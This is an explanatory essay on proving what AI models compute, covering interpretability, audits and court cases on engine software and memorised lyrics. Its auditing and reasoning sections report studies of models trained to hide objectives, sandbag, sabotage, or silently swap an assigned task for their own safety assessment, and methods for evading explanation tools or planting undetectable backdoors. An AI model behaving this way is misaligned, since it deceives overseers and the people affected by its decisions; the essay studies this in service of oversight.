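To find out whether the model uses the information, the expert has to intervene in its internal activity. The expert usually runs the model on two versions of an application, one with a 1990 degree and one with a 2012 degree, and saves the internal activity from both. The expert then reruns the 2012 version with one internal variable set to its value from the 1990 run. If the score falls nearly to the 1990 version's score, changing that variable is enough to produce the effect.

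Interventions can mislead, too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model ten questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with values from other capital questions barely changed the answers, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons' signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about any particular capital. An expert who switches off some neurons in the hiring model and sees the age effect disappear should therefore also test what happens when those neurons are given values from applicants of other ages.

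Circuit analysis is the most ambitious method. The expert treats the model as a diagram of connected components, searches for a small part that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and explains what each component in that part does. A successful analysis would support a claim such as "these components estimate age and lower the score", but would prove it only if no conflicting analysis did equally well.

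### Many explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanations of what a model computes are identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity.

They used networks that compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose a tiny hiring model flags an application for review if exactly one of two facts holds: the applicant graduated before 2000, or the applicant has more than 20 years' experience. Two experts could explain it differently:

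- The model checks whether either fact holds, then makes an exception if both do. Its first step looks for any sign that the applicant is older.
- The model looks for an early degree without long experience, or long experience without an early degree. It is checking whether the career history adds up.

Both explanations give the right output in all four possible cases. The applicant's expert would prefer the one with an age-like step, and the vendor's expert would prefer the other. One might expect inspecting the network to settle the matter.

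Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. They ran every possible part of it on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they worked layer by layer to list every way of interpreting the neurons as logic gates that fit their activity. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

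They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each algorithm's steps might be located. A placement passed only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 placements that passed, including some for each algorithm. Most explanations from the two searches were incompatible with one another.

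Larger networks made the problem worse. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, which is mildly encouraging because real models do many things.

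The lack of a unique explanation matters more for some claims than for others. Méloux's group point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique, if it predicts what the model does and helps people control it. An applicant can directly prove that altering a certain variable alters the score. A claim that the model estimates age is harder to prove, because the vendor's expert may have an equally valid explanation in which it doesn't.

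*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that published apparently valid explanations of the same model but gave contradictory mechanisms. It suggests preferring explanations that are hard to adjust when new results don't fit. A court could apply this by making each side's expert predict the results of new interventions on the model before anyone runs them.

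### Whether real language models have the same problem

Three studies from 2026 looked for the same problem in general-purpose language models and reached different conclusions about how serious it is.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most reassuring evidence, because it suggests that two experts with different wiring diagrams might be describing the same computation. The researchers studied how five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy an item from earlier in a text. They searched for the circuit separately with common and rare items, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and repeated each search three times. The resulting 75 circuits had noticeably different connections, and the circuits for rare items were larger. But circuits found with one kind of item worked broadly on the others. In all but the smallest model,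 a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained some small models to follow two different rules, and their tests did detect a difference in that case.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would file the same statement, which is closer to the question a court would ask. Mahale had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The study varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a component and how to score a circuit, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a developer might file under the EU AI Act, describing which layers perform the task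 and how widely the computation is spread.

Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of combinations, attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the next, from 28 per cent, to a small circuit in the late layers. Making every analyst use the same scoring method reduced the disagreement only to 59 per cent. Mahale proposes that a statement should be fit to file only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses agree on it. Mahale tried versions ranging from very general to detailed, and none reached that level. The closest, a very general version written for the person affected by a decision, had the agreement of just under three quarters of the analyses.

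The 73 per cent rate of disagreement probably exaggerates how often careful experts would differ. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's more than 32,000 connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half of the examples right, so an expert would have little reason to file one. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent. That is still high for evidence that might decide a case. Even among circuits with 2,000 connections, statements differed 57 per cent of the time.

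The two studies conflict on whether different circuits do the same thing. Mahale's circuits got the same examples right barely more often than chance would predict, so they were not interchangeable. The most likely reason for the conflict is that Mahale changed the method, while Makou's group changed the words and kept the method. If so, a court could reduce disagreement between experts by requiring both to use the same method, but it would have to choose one without knowing which is right. Mahale plans to repeat the study on a model from the family Makou's group used, which should help explain the conflict.

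Yavuz's results fall somewhere in between. In a second experiment, three small models from different companies answered questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To reach the answer, Scar, the model has to identify Simba. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) in 28 of 32 tests, while copying the activity of random neurons never did.

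Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's answer. In 17 of the 28 successful tests, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This happened in 13 of the 15 tests where the model's confidence in its original answer was low, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was high. Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds for hiring models, a claim that particular neurons caused a rejection would be weakest for applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist.

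None of these studies involved a concept like age, and all the models they examined were far smaller than the leading ones. Mahale's statements were about where a computation happens, and experts might agree that a model estimates age while disagreeing about where it does so. The studies don't show that a mechanism is impossible to prove, but a single circuit diagram from one side's expert shouldn't count as proof.

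### Searching for a planted objective

The circuit studies start from a known behaviour, but regulators and outside evaluators often have to find out whether a hidden one exists. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could do this in an auditing game. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how the company trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The invented biases included favouring chocolate in recipes and unnecessary decimal places. Anthropic also trained the model not to reveal that it was exploiting them, then asked four teams to investigate.

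Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access matters most, but later trials with AI auditors also suggest that access to training data matters. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator won the same game 13 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent when the company pooled the findings of many copies. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning.

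*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied text openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58 per cent. It needed no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some models and made results worse with others.

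Success depended heavily on how the models were trained. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22 per cent, and no tool added more than about two percentage points to plain conversation. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which is easier than a claimant's usual task of committing to one allegation. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better and succeed more often.

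The benchmark's answer key may also be imperfect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used criteria fixed in advance to screen 13 of the smaller models released with the benchmark, and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. The paper's own detection method then worked on all 7. Some of an auditor's apparent failures could therefore be on models where there was little to find.

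*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors two similar models, one of them trained on harmful data, and found that auditors of language models needed hints about what kind of behaviour to look for. The rejected applicant has an easier task than these auditors because she already suspects that the model used her age. A lawsuit provides this kind of hint, but a regulator who asks whether a model has any dangerous tendency doesn't have one.

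An audit can also wrongly flag a harmless model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, auditors looked for models that deliberately hid their abilities. Extra training could bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which made them look as if they had been hiding something. Results are better when a model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI auditor caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of two harmless ones. Five models are too few to establish a low error rate, though, and models that conceal their aims are harder to catch and more worrying.

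### A model's own account of its reasoning

If the hiring model is a language model, the easiest test is to ask it why it rejected somebody, or to read the reasoning it writes before giving a score. A court might treat the model's account like a witness's explanation. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, stress that being faithful is different from being correct. A model can give a sound argument for a good decision that it reached in some other way.

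One way to measure the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning is to slip a hint into a question and, when the hint affects the answer, check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models this way and found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of such cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. The rates also depended on the method used to judge the reasoning. Switching from one method to another lowered one model's score from 81 to 72 per cent and raised another's from 85 to 95.

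Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that graduation year affected a rejection, and that the model's reasoning would mention the year 70 per cent of the time if it had, and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention the year, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. If the model mentions such influences only 40 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. A mention is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one, which is almost no evidence if the vendor has trained the model never to mention age.

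Other tests are less favourable. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that in most general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the written steps were necessary to the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. A vendor that wanted to rely on its model's reasoning would have to test that model on job applications, since a good result on arithmetic may not carry over.

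Unfaithful reasoning can also look conscientious. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied cases where models silently departed from their assigned task. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the documents' structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced the task with its own safety assessment. A reader who saw only the reasoning, without the original instruction, would not have noticed the departure.

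*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) proposes two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence of what it reports. The statement must be about the model that produces it, and the state it describes must be among its causes. The paper studies statements about consciousness in fairly small models and traces most of the standard denials to example dialogues that developers chose for later training. It concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. By the same reasoning, if a vendor trained a hiring model to output "I do not consider age," that sentence is better evidence of what the vendor wanted the model to output than of whether the model considers age.

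Shen's group try to check written reasoning against the model's internal computation by tracing a small circuit for each sentence and measuring the mismatch. The idea is sensible but depends on circuit tracing, so parties who disagree about the reasoning could end up arguing about the circuit instead.

### How a party can get the explanation it wants

When many analyses are defensible, a party can run a lot of them and present the one it likes. In Mahale's study, only 6.5 per cent of combinations led to the conclusion that a widely spread circuit in the late layers performed the computation. An analyst who tried 50 combinations at random would have a better than 95 per cent chance of getting that result at least once, and could then describe the method in full without saying anything false. To recognise that the result had been selected, the opponent would need to know about the other 49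 analyses.

A standard remedy in science is to fix the method before seeing any results. Mahale proposes making the party list every defensible analysis and report what share of them agree. The regulator then doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct, but the party could still keep the list short, so the other side should be able to add to it.

A developer can also build a model that produces misleading test results. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with two popular tools that explain a decision by altering the input slightly and recording how the output changes. Many of the altered inputs look artificial. The paper describes a model that used race for realistic records and a harmless feature for artificial ones, and the tools mostly attributed its decisions to the harmless feature. A hiring model could likewise switch to harmless features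 for paired test applications if the edited versions looked odd, for example because a 2012 degree came after a 1991 graduate job. The applicant's best protection is to test with realistic applications that the vendor can't recognise as tests.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a secret trigger that a challenger could not find with any feasible amount of querying. For some simple kinds of network, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the trigger either. A vendor with an ordinary commercial product has little reason to do this, and a trigger that affected every older applicant would show up in the shortlisting rates. The result matters more to a regulator who wants proof that a powerful model has no hidden behaviour, because no general test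 can provide that proof.

### What machine-checked proofs can settle

By contrast, developers can sometimes prove things about ordinary code outright. In formal verification, someone writes the desired property as a mathematical statement, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the code satisfies it. The proof applies to every input that the statement covers, including those nobody thought to test.

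Verifying software with machine-checked proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now write these proofs about ordinary code, which greatly reduces the labor required.

Developers' argument that proving anything about their software would cost too much is therefore getting weaker. But a proof shows only that the software meets its specification. A verified accounting system could still charge a branch for the wrong thing if the people who wrote the specification misunderstood the business.

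The hiring vendor could use this method on the ordinary code around its model to prove that, for every possible application, the software deletes the graduation-year field before the model receives anything. That proof would be better evidence that the model doesn't read the field than any number of paired tests. But the model could still infer age from a sentence such as "I have worked in sales for thirty years".

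Proofs about the model itself are harder, because a neural network has no single term for graduation year. Researchers have proved limits on the outputs of small networks, such as 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but the work required grows quickly with the size of the network. The parties would also have to agree on a numerical definition of "does not estimate age", as they would for cryptographic proofs.

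Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in a method called compact proofs, which uses an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about how well the network performs. A wrong explanation gives a longer proof or a weaker guarantee. If the method worked on large models, people could use it to compare two experts' explanations without relying on which was more persuasive.

### How provable each claim is now

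The four claims about the hiring model differ in how well anybody can prove them, and in whether the same evidence can disprove them.

| Claim | Proving it | Disproving it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Good | Good, within a margin of error | Whoever has the scores and ages |
| Dependence | Good | Good for the kinds of application tested | Anyone who can run enough realistic queries |
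| Mechanism | Partial | Very poor | An expert with the weights |
| Purpose | Good if records survive | Moderate | Whoever has the developer's records |

A claim of pattern is technically the easiest to prove, because the statistical methods are old and reliable, but it can be one of the hardest for an outsider because the employer and vendor usually have the data, as the applicants suing Workday found. A claim of dependence is the most practical for a challenger, who needs only query access to test it, and the developer can respond with the same kind of tests. Neither side can rule out an effect in job applications unlike those it tested.

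Proving purpose depends mostly on evidence about people, so progress in interpretability does little to help. Training data is a partial exception because it helped the teams in the auditing game find what the model was doing, and it would also help an applicant show what the vendor had trained the model to do.

An expert with the model's weights can often show that an internal variable carries information about age and that changing the variable changes the score. If the expert used a good set of interventions, the right controls and a method fixed in advance, a court could reasonably find that both points are more likely than not to be true. This evidence usually isn't enough to establish the broader claim that the model works by estimating age, because another explanation may fit equally well. Nobody can currently prove that a large network does not estimate age. The vendor knows more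 about how it trained the model, but once the applicant's expert has the same weights and data, the vendor's engineers have no reliable method that the expert lacks.

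## What courts required as proof when the inner working of software was in issue

In an English trial over diesel emissions, most of the claimants' allegations failed even though their experts could read the engine software and test the cars. In a Munich case over song lyrics, the claimant relied mainly on ChatGPT's outputs and persuaded the court that its underlying models contained the lyrics. The outcomes differed in large part because the courts applied different views of what the law required the claimant to prove.

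### Volkswagen's test mode

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are dangerous to health. When the cars in these cases went on sale, a new model had to stay under a NOx limit during a laboratory test of about 20 minutes, in which the car ran on rollers at a fixed pattern of speeds. EU law also prohibited "defeat devices", which are, roughly, design elements that sense conditions such as temperature or speed and make the emissions controls less effective in normal driving.

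Volkswagen's software checked whether the car was following the test's driving pattern. While it was, the engine recirculated a lot of exhaust gas into the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature and so reduces NOx. Once the driving departed from the pattern, typically after a few seconds, the software switched to settings that recirculated less. In the judgment from the later English trial, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) traces the discovery to researchers at West Virginia University who measured emissions on the road.

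Those measurements showed a pattern but not its cause. American regulators got an explanation by making clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel cars without one, and the company admitted to the software in September 2015. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later confirmed the mechanism in *How They Did It* by examining the software itself, where they found stored curves of distance against time that matched official test cycles.

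The English High Court held in 2020 that the software switch was a defeat device. The car would have failed the emissions test in its road mode, which left little doubt about the purpose of the switch.

### The diesel trial

The later trial concerned harder cases. About 1.6 million owners were suing a wide range of manufacturers, and the court examined 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan. Nobody alleged that any of these cars had Volkswagen's device. The claimants alleged about 40 other devices, many of which reduced exhaust recirculation when the air was cold, the car was high above sea level or the driver accelerated hard. They said about seven of the devices detected the emissions test.

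In July 2026 the judge divided the burden of proof as follows.

1. The claimants must prove that a car contains a defeat device. If their case depends on the emissions controls becoming less effective outside the test, they must prove that too.
2. The manufacturer must then prove an exception, for example that the device protects the engine against sudden damage.
3. If the manufacturer makes an initial case for that exception, the claimants must rebut it. If they say that another technology would have made the device unnecessary, they must prove that it existed and was available.

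The first two steps seem right, since the manufacturer knows best why it needed a device. The third is more doubtful, because a carmaker designing an engine in 2010, unlike a car owner, knew which technologies its suppliers were offering and what they cost. Germany's highest civil court normally requires the manufacturer to prove that a device is permissible, and says that courts must not demand too much of claimants in proving that a device exists.

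### Why reading the software was not enough

Engine software is far easier to read than a neural network because engineers choose its settings. An expert can see that recirculation falls when the outside air drops below 15°C and infer that the engine should then produce more NOx. Lawyers in the case called this desktop analysis, and the judge thought it unlikely to prove reduced effectiveness without test data.

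One reason is that an engine has no single normal setting to compare with. Recirculation changes constantly, even during the official test. The software also has tens of thousands of adjustable settings, and when one control does less, another may do more. Engines also need less recirculation in the cold, because otherwise the fuel may not burn steadily. A setting that looks suspicious on its own may therefore have little effect on emissions or be unavoidable.

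So the parties restored the original software in the sample cars and tested them at three laboratories and on the road. The tests were of limited help. All the road tests took place in April and May, so they showed little about cold weather, and some of the disputed functions never switched on in any test. One expert thought that repeat results on the same rollers typically varied by 10 per cent either way. If that range covers 95 per cent of tests, an expert would need about 16 tests with a device on and 16 with it off to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent rise in NOx. The parties had time for very few repeats. The hiring model would be much easier to test, because an expert can use it to score thousands of applications in an afternoon and the weather doesn't affect the results.

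The dispute over a Mercedes device that controlled engine coolant shows how a good desktop argument can fail. Under certain conditions, the software held the coolant at about 70°C when the engine would otherwise have run hotter. A cooler engine produces less NOx and delays other settings that cut exhaust gas recirculation once the engine is hot. Mercedes accepted in its written case that the device reduced NOx. The claimants could therefore argue that the emissions controls worked less well whenever the device was off, as it usually was on the road.

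Engineers ran the official test with the device disabled, and NOx emissions were 6.4 per cent over the legal limit, a gap small enough to be ordinary variation between tests. To disable the device, they had to hold the engine at 3,200 revolutions per minute for five seconds, which produced extra NOx. The coolant reached 80°C, the point at which a cut in recirculation begins, only about half a minute before the end of the test, so the device seemed to have had little opportunity to delay that cut. But the data also suggested that the device had been on for two minutes of the test, when it was supposed to be disabled.

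The judge called the evidence on reduced effectiveness "extremely unclear" and thought it "very slightly" favored Mercedes. The claimants had the burden of proof, so they lost that point. Researchers who switch off parts of a neural network face the same difficulty, since the intervention may change more than they intended or fail to remove what they are studying.

### How the judge found purpose

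The coolant device was still unlawful. The judge read the regulation to mean that a defeat device is one that senses the test, or conditions at the test's boundary, and is meant to make the emissions controls work better there than on the road. A claimant who proves this doesn't also need to measure the loss of effectiveness.

The evidence of the device's purpose came mainly from its settings. The official test takes place between 20 and 30°C and lasts 1,180 seconds. The device worked only between 15 and 35°C, and a timer switched it off after 1,300 to 1,600 seconds when the engine started at test temperatures. It rarely operated on the road. An internal Mercedes document about removing the device noted that the coolant would no longer stay at 70°C during the test. Mercedes removed it, apparently without needing any new technology.

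Cockerill described two hallmarks of a device that covertly recognises the test. Its settings lie close to the test's limits, and there is no good reason to have put them there. In practice this works rather like a rebuttable presumption, because once the claimants show a close fit, the manufacturer needs a credible innocent explanation. The same reasoning would not work for most of the other alleged devices, because their settings did not follow the test so closely.

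The second device, in some Peugeot-Citroën cars, split the main injection of fuel into two under seven conditions, all of which occurred together in the fastest part of the test. A later ruling in the same litigation, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Mr Justice Constable, 2026), records as evidence against the device that it operated for one second across all the road tests. The trial judge accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still found that it recognised the test. For this device, the claimants also proved reduced effectiveness.

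These findings make "purpose" a narrower idea than it was in the hiring case. The judge said expressly that she was not finding that Mercedes had intended to cheat. She asked what the design was for, judging by its settings and the lack of another explanation, not what any engineer wanted. The High Court's press summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), states the requirement more strongly, as an "intention" to make the controls work differently under test. If such an intention were required, the Mercedes finding would be harder to defend.

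### Partisan experts and missing engineers

The experts who helped the judge assess this evidence had each spent most of their career on one side. In the Mercedes case, the claimants called Mr Smithers, a chemical engineer who had often given evidence for claimants in similar disputes and had never calibrated an exhaust recirculation system. Mercedes called Mr Day of Ricardo, an engineering company, who had calibrated engines of this generation for manufacturers. The judge thought neither was "sufficiently distant from the fray" to be given the fullest confidence.

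The judge preferred Mr Day's evidence overall, partly because he had more expertise. She also noted that Mr Smithers paused for a long time before conceding obvious points, such as that an engine can work hard at any time of year. A witness's pauses are weak evidence of how an engine works, but she did not rely on manner alone. When Mr Day suggested that 70°C was a "sweet spot" for reducing both NOx and soot, she rejected this as the reason for the device, because no document from the time mentioned it and Mercedes had told the German regulator that the reason was engine protection.

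The claimants' software expert, Dr Heitz, lost large parts of his report before the trial because he had strayed into mechanical engineering. He maintained that nobody could explain the software properly without it. His objection had some merit, since the dispute was about what software did to a physical engine, but the court had other experts on the engineering. Even with the work divided this way, some questions in cross-examination were so detailed that the experts could not remember everything they needed to answer them.

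Mercedes called none of its own engineers, and the claimants asked the judge to infer a long list of facts from their absence. One was that Mercedes had designed its cars to use less exhaust recirculation outside the test mainly to save fuel. The judge followed *Efobi*, the Royal Mail case, and refused to draw such broad inferences. On the coolant device, she considered two named engineers individually and found that neither was likely to have had relevant evidence. Mercedes pointed out that it had disclosed more than 670,000 documents, of which the claimants had put about 150 before the court.

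Mercedes's failure to call witnesses still hurt its case. The judge inferred the coolant device's purpose from its settings, then found no evidence of any reason unconnected with the test. If there was such a reason, an engineer might have explained it. Failing to call witnesses can thus matter a good deal even without an adverse inference, if the other side has already proved something that needs an answer.

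### A wider definition in the EU

The European Court of Justice reads the same definition more broadly. *GSMB Invest* (2022) concerned Volkswagen software under which exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. The court held that this was a defeat device because Europeans also normally drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes. It later treated a 15 per cent cut in recirculation as enough to make software a defeat device. The court allows the engine-protection exception only where the device is needed to avoid an immediate danger and no other technical solution existed. It never allows the exception for a device that operates for most of the year.

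On this approach, the settings alone nearly prove the case. In 2024 a German administrative court held that any increase in the engine's raw NOx was enough. The English claimants could point to many such settings.

Cockerill was free to depart from *GSMB Invest* because the European court decided it after the Brexit transition period ended. She was bound only by an earlier decision, from December 2020, about software that detected when a car was being tested. She had some good reasons to depart. The European court had relied on a statement that diesel cars must pass a cold-start test at −7°C, but the regulation says that test does not apply to diesels. It had also treated it as agreed that temperatures below 15°C and altitudes above 1,000 metres were normal, which the parties in the English case disputed at length.

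Her argument from practicality is less convincing. She thought the difficulty of proving the claimants' wider case, with its road tests and hypothetical engines, strongly indicated that the narrower reading was correct. But a court can also respond to that difficulty by requiring less proof, as the German court did when it ignored the size of the effect. Manufacturers would then bear more of the risk when the evidence is uncertain, and the law would cover some settings that make no practical difference.

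The judge also recorded what she would have decided under a wider definition, in case an appeal succeeds. According to Constable, the claimants would have proved one of ten alleged devices against Mercedes, three of six against Peugeot-Citroën and four of eight against each of Renault and Nissan. By the claimants' count, that would have affected 12 of the 20 sample cars. The claimants are seeking permission to appeal. In August 2026 Constable paused the damages trial for the other manufacturers but refused to do so for Mercedes, whose trial was due to start on 26 October.

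### What full access settled

Few challengers will get as much access as these claimants had. The experts could read the temperature at which a device switched on or the length of a timer, which settled most of the questions about how the devices worked. The access still left open how much each device affected emissions, why engineers had chosen its settings, and which baseline the law uses to judge a car's performance on the road.

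The judge decided claims about mechanism and purpose when she found the two unlawful devices. Most of her alternative findings were about dependence, meaning whether changing the settings changed the emissions. The claimants often failed on dependence because nobody had run a suitable test. The burden of proof can therefore decide a case even after the developer has handed over its software.

### Lyrics in a language model

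GEMA, a German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. The models at issue were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and do not store particular texts.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It compared ChatGPT's outputs with the lyrics in the training data, concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, and inferred that the model's parameters contained them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models and remarked that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail".

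This is a sound way to prove that a model has retained a text, provided the tester rules out that the prompt supplied the words or that the chatbot looked them up online. The words must then have come from the model.

The court inferred from a pattern in the outputs that the model contained the lyrics in a form that people could get out, and this was enough for GEMA. The court did not decide any further claim about mechanism, such as which parameters hold a chorus or how the model retrieves it. It also did not need to know whether OpenAI wanted its models to memorise lyrics. The rejected job applicant would have to show not only that the model contained the information but also that it used it.

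The court held that both the memorised text and the chatbot's output were reproductions under copyright law. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that Germany's exception for text and data mining covered copies made while preparing the training data, but not the training of the model. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and to disclose information, and left damages for later.

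Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched "reproduction" to cover incidental memorisation during training. This objection is to the legal conclusion, so it would stand even if everyone agreed that the model could recite every lyric perfectly.

### Photographs in an image model

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled against Getty Images, a photo agency that was suing Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty had originally complained about the model's training, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the UK.

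Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs. It argued that it only had to show that making the model's weights in the UK would have involved infringing copyright, according to Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, holding that an infringing copy has to be a copy. She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could qualify in principle. But on the evidence, Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored Getty's works, according to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

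The judgment therefore decided a question of law, on the basis that this model held no copies, and settled almost nothing about how to prove what a model contains. Unlike the Munich case, it involved no dispute over a pattern of copied outputs that might have shown that the model did hold copies.

### Where the two courts disagree

The two rulings on whether weights contain works could both be correct, because the facts differed. One court examined a language model that had recited whole passages of lyrics, while the other examined an image model whose challenger did not claim that it stored her pictures or anyone else's. The conflict is therefore smaller than the direct contradiction that The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes.

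The Munich and London courts may disagree on the law, but the disagreement is untested. The Munich court treated a text as copied if the model could reproduce it, even though the parameters hold only numbers from which the model calculates probabilities. If a claimant proved that a model could reproduce a work, an English court would have to decide whether the parameters store that work "in any medium". The London judge had no such evidence, so it is hard to say how she would have ruled.

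Neither ruling was final when issued. OpenAI said it would appeal, and Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the case could also go to the European Court of Justice. GEMA brought a second case, against the music generator Suno, before the same Munich chamber. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Tobitt (2025) reports her view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, lists that appeal as pending.

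Getty could gain fairly little from winning the appeal. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of the model enters the UK. Stability might therefore avoid liability by offering only the web version, since it runs on servers abroad. But a win would free later claimants from having to prove what a model's weights contain.

### How researchers measure memorised text

A single recited lyric shows that a model has retained that lyric. Researchers have also developed ways to measure how much of a longer work a model retains. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used models whose weights are public. Their method works like this:

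1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from a book. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens.
3. Calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each correct token in turn.
4. Move a few words further into the book and repeat.

This test is demanding because the token probabilities are multiplied together. A model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce the exact passage only about once in 200 attempts. To produce it half the time, the model must give the correct token a chance of about 98.6 per cent on average. A general grasp of English prose cannot plausibly explain so high a figure. In the Munich case, the probabilities for the memorised lyrics were often close to 100 per cent, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised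 by ChatGPT*.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce passages from it at least half the time. An earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised about 4 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, and most of the models had not memorised most of the books. These percentages depend on how often a model must reproduce a passage for it to count as memorised, so an expert should set that threshold before running the test.

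Kadrey was the lead claimant in the American case against Meta. In June 2025 the judge noted evidence that Llama would not produce more than about 50 words from any of the claimants' books, even under prompts designed to extract them. That fits the low figure for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but would have been quite wrong for Harry Potter, so a court needs evidence about the particular work and model. The American court was deciding a question about a pattern of outputs and, as Taylor Wessing notes, it considered memorisation only for its effect on the market and did not ask whether the weights were themselves copies.

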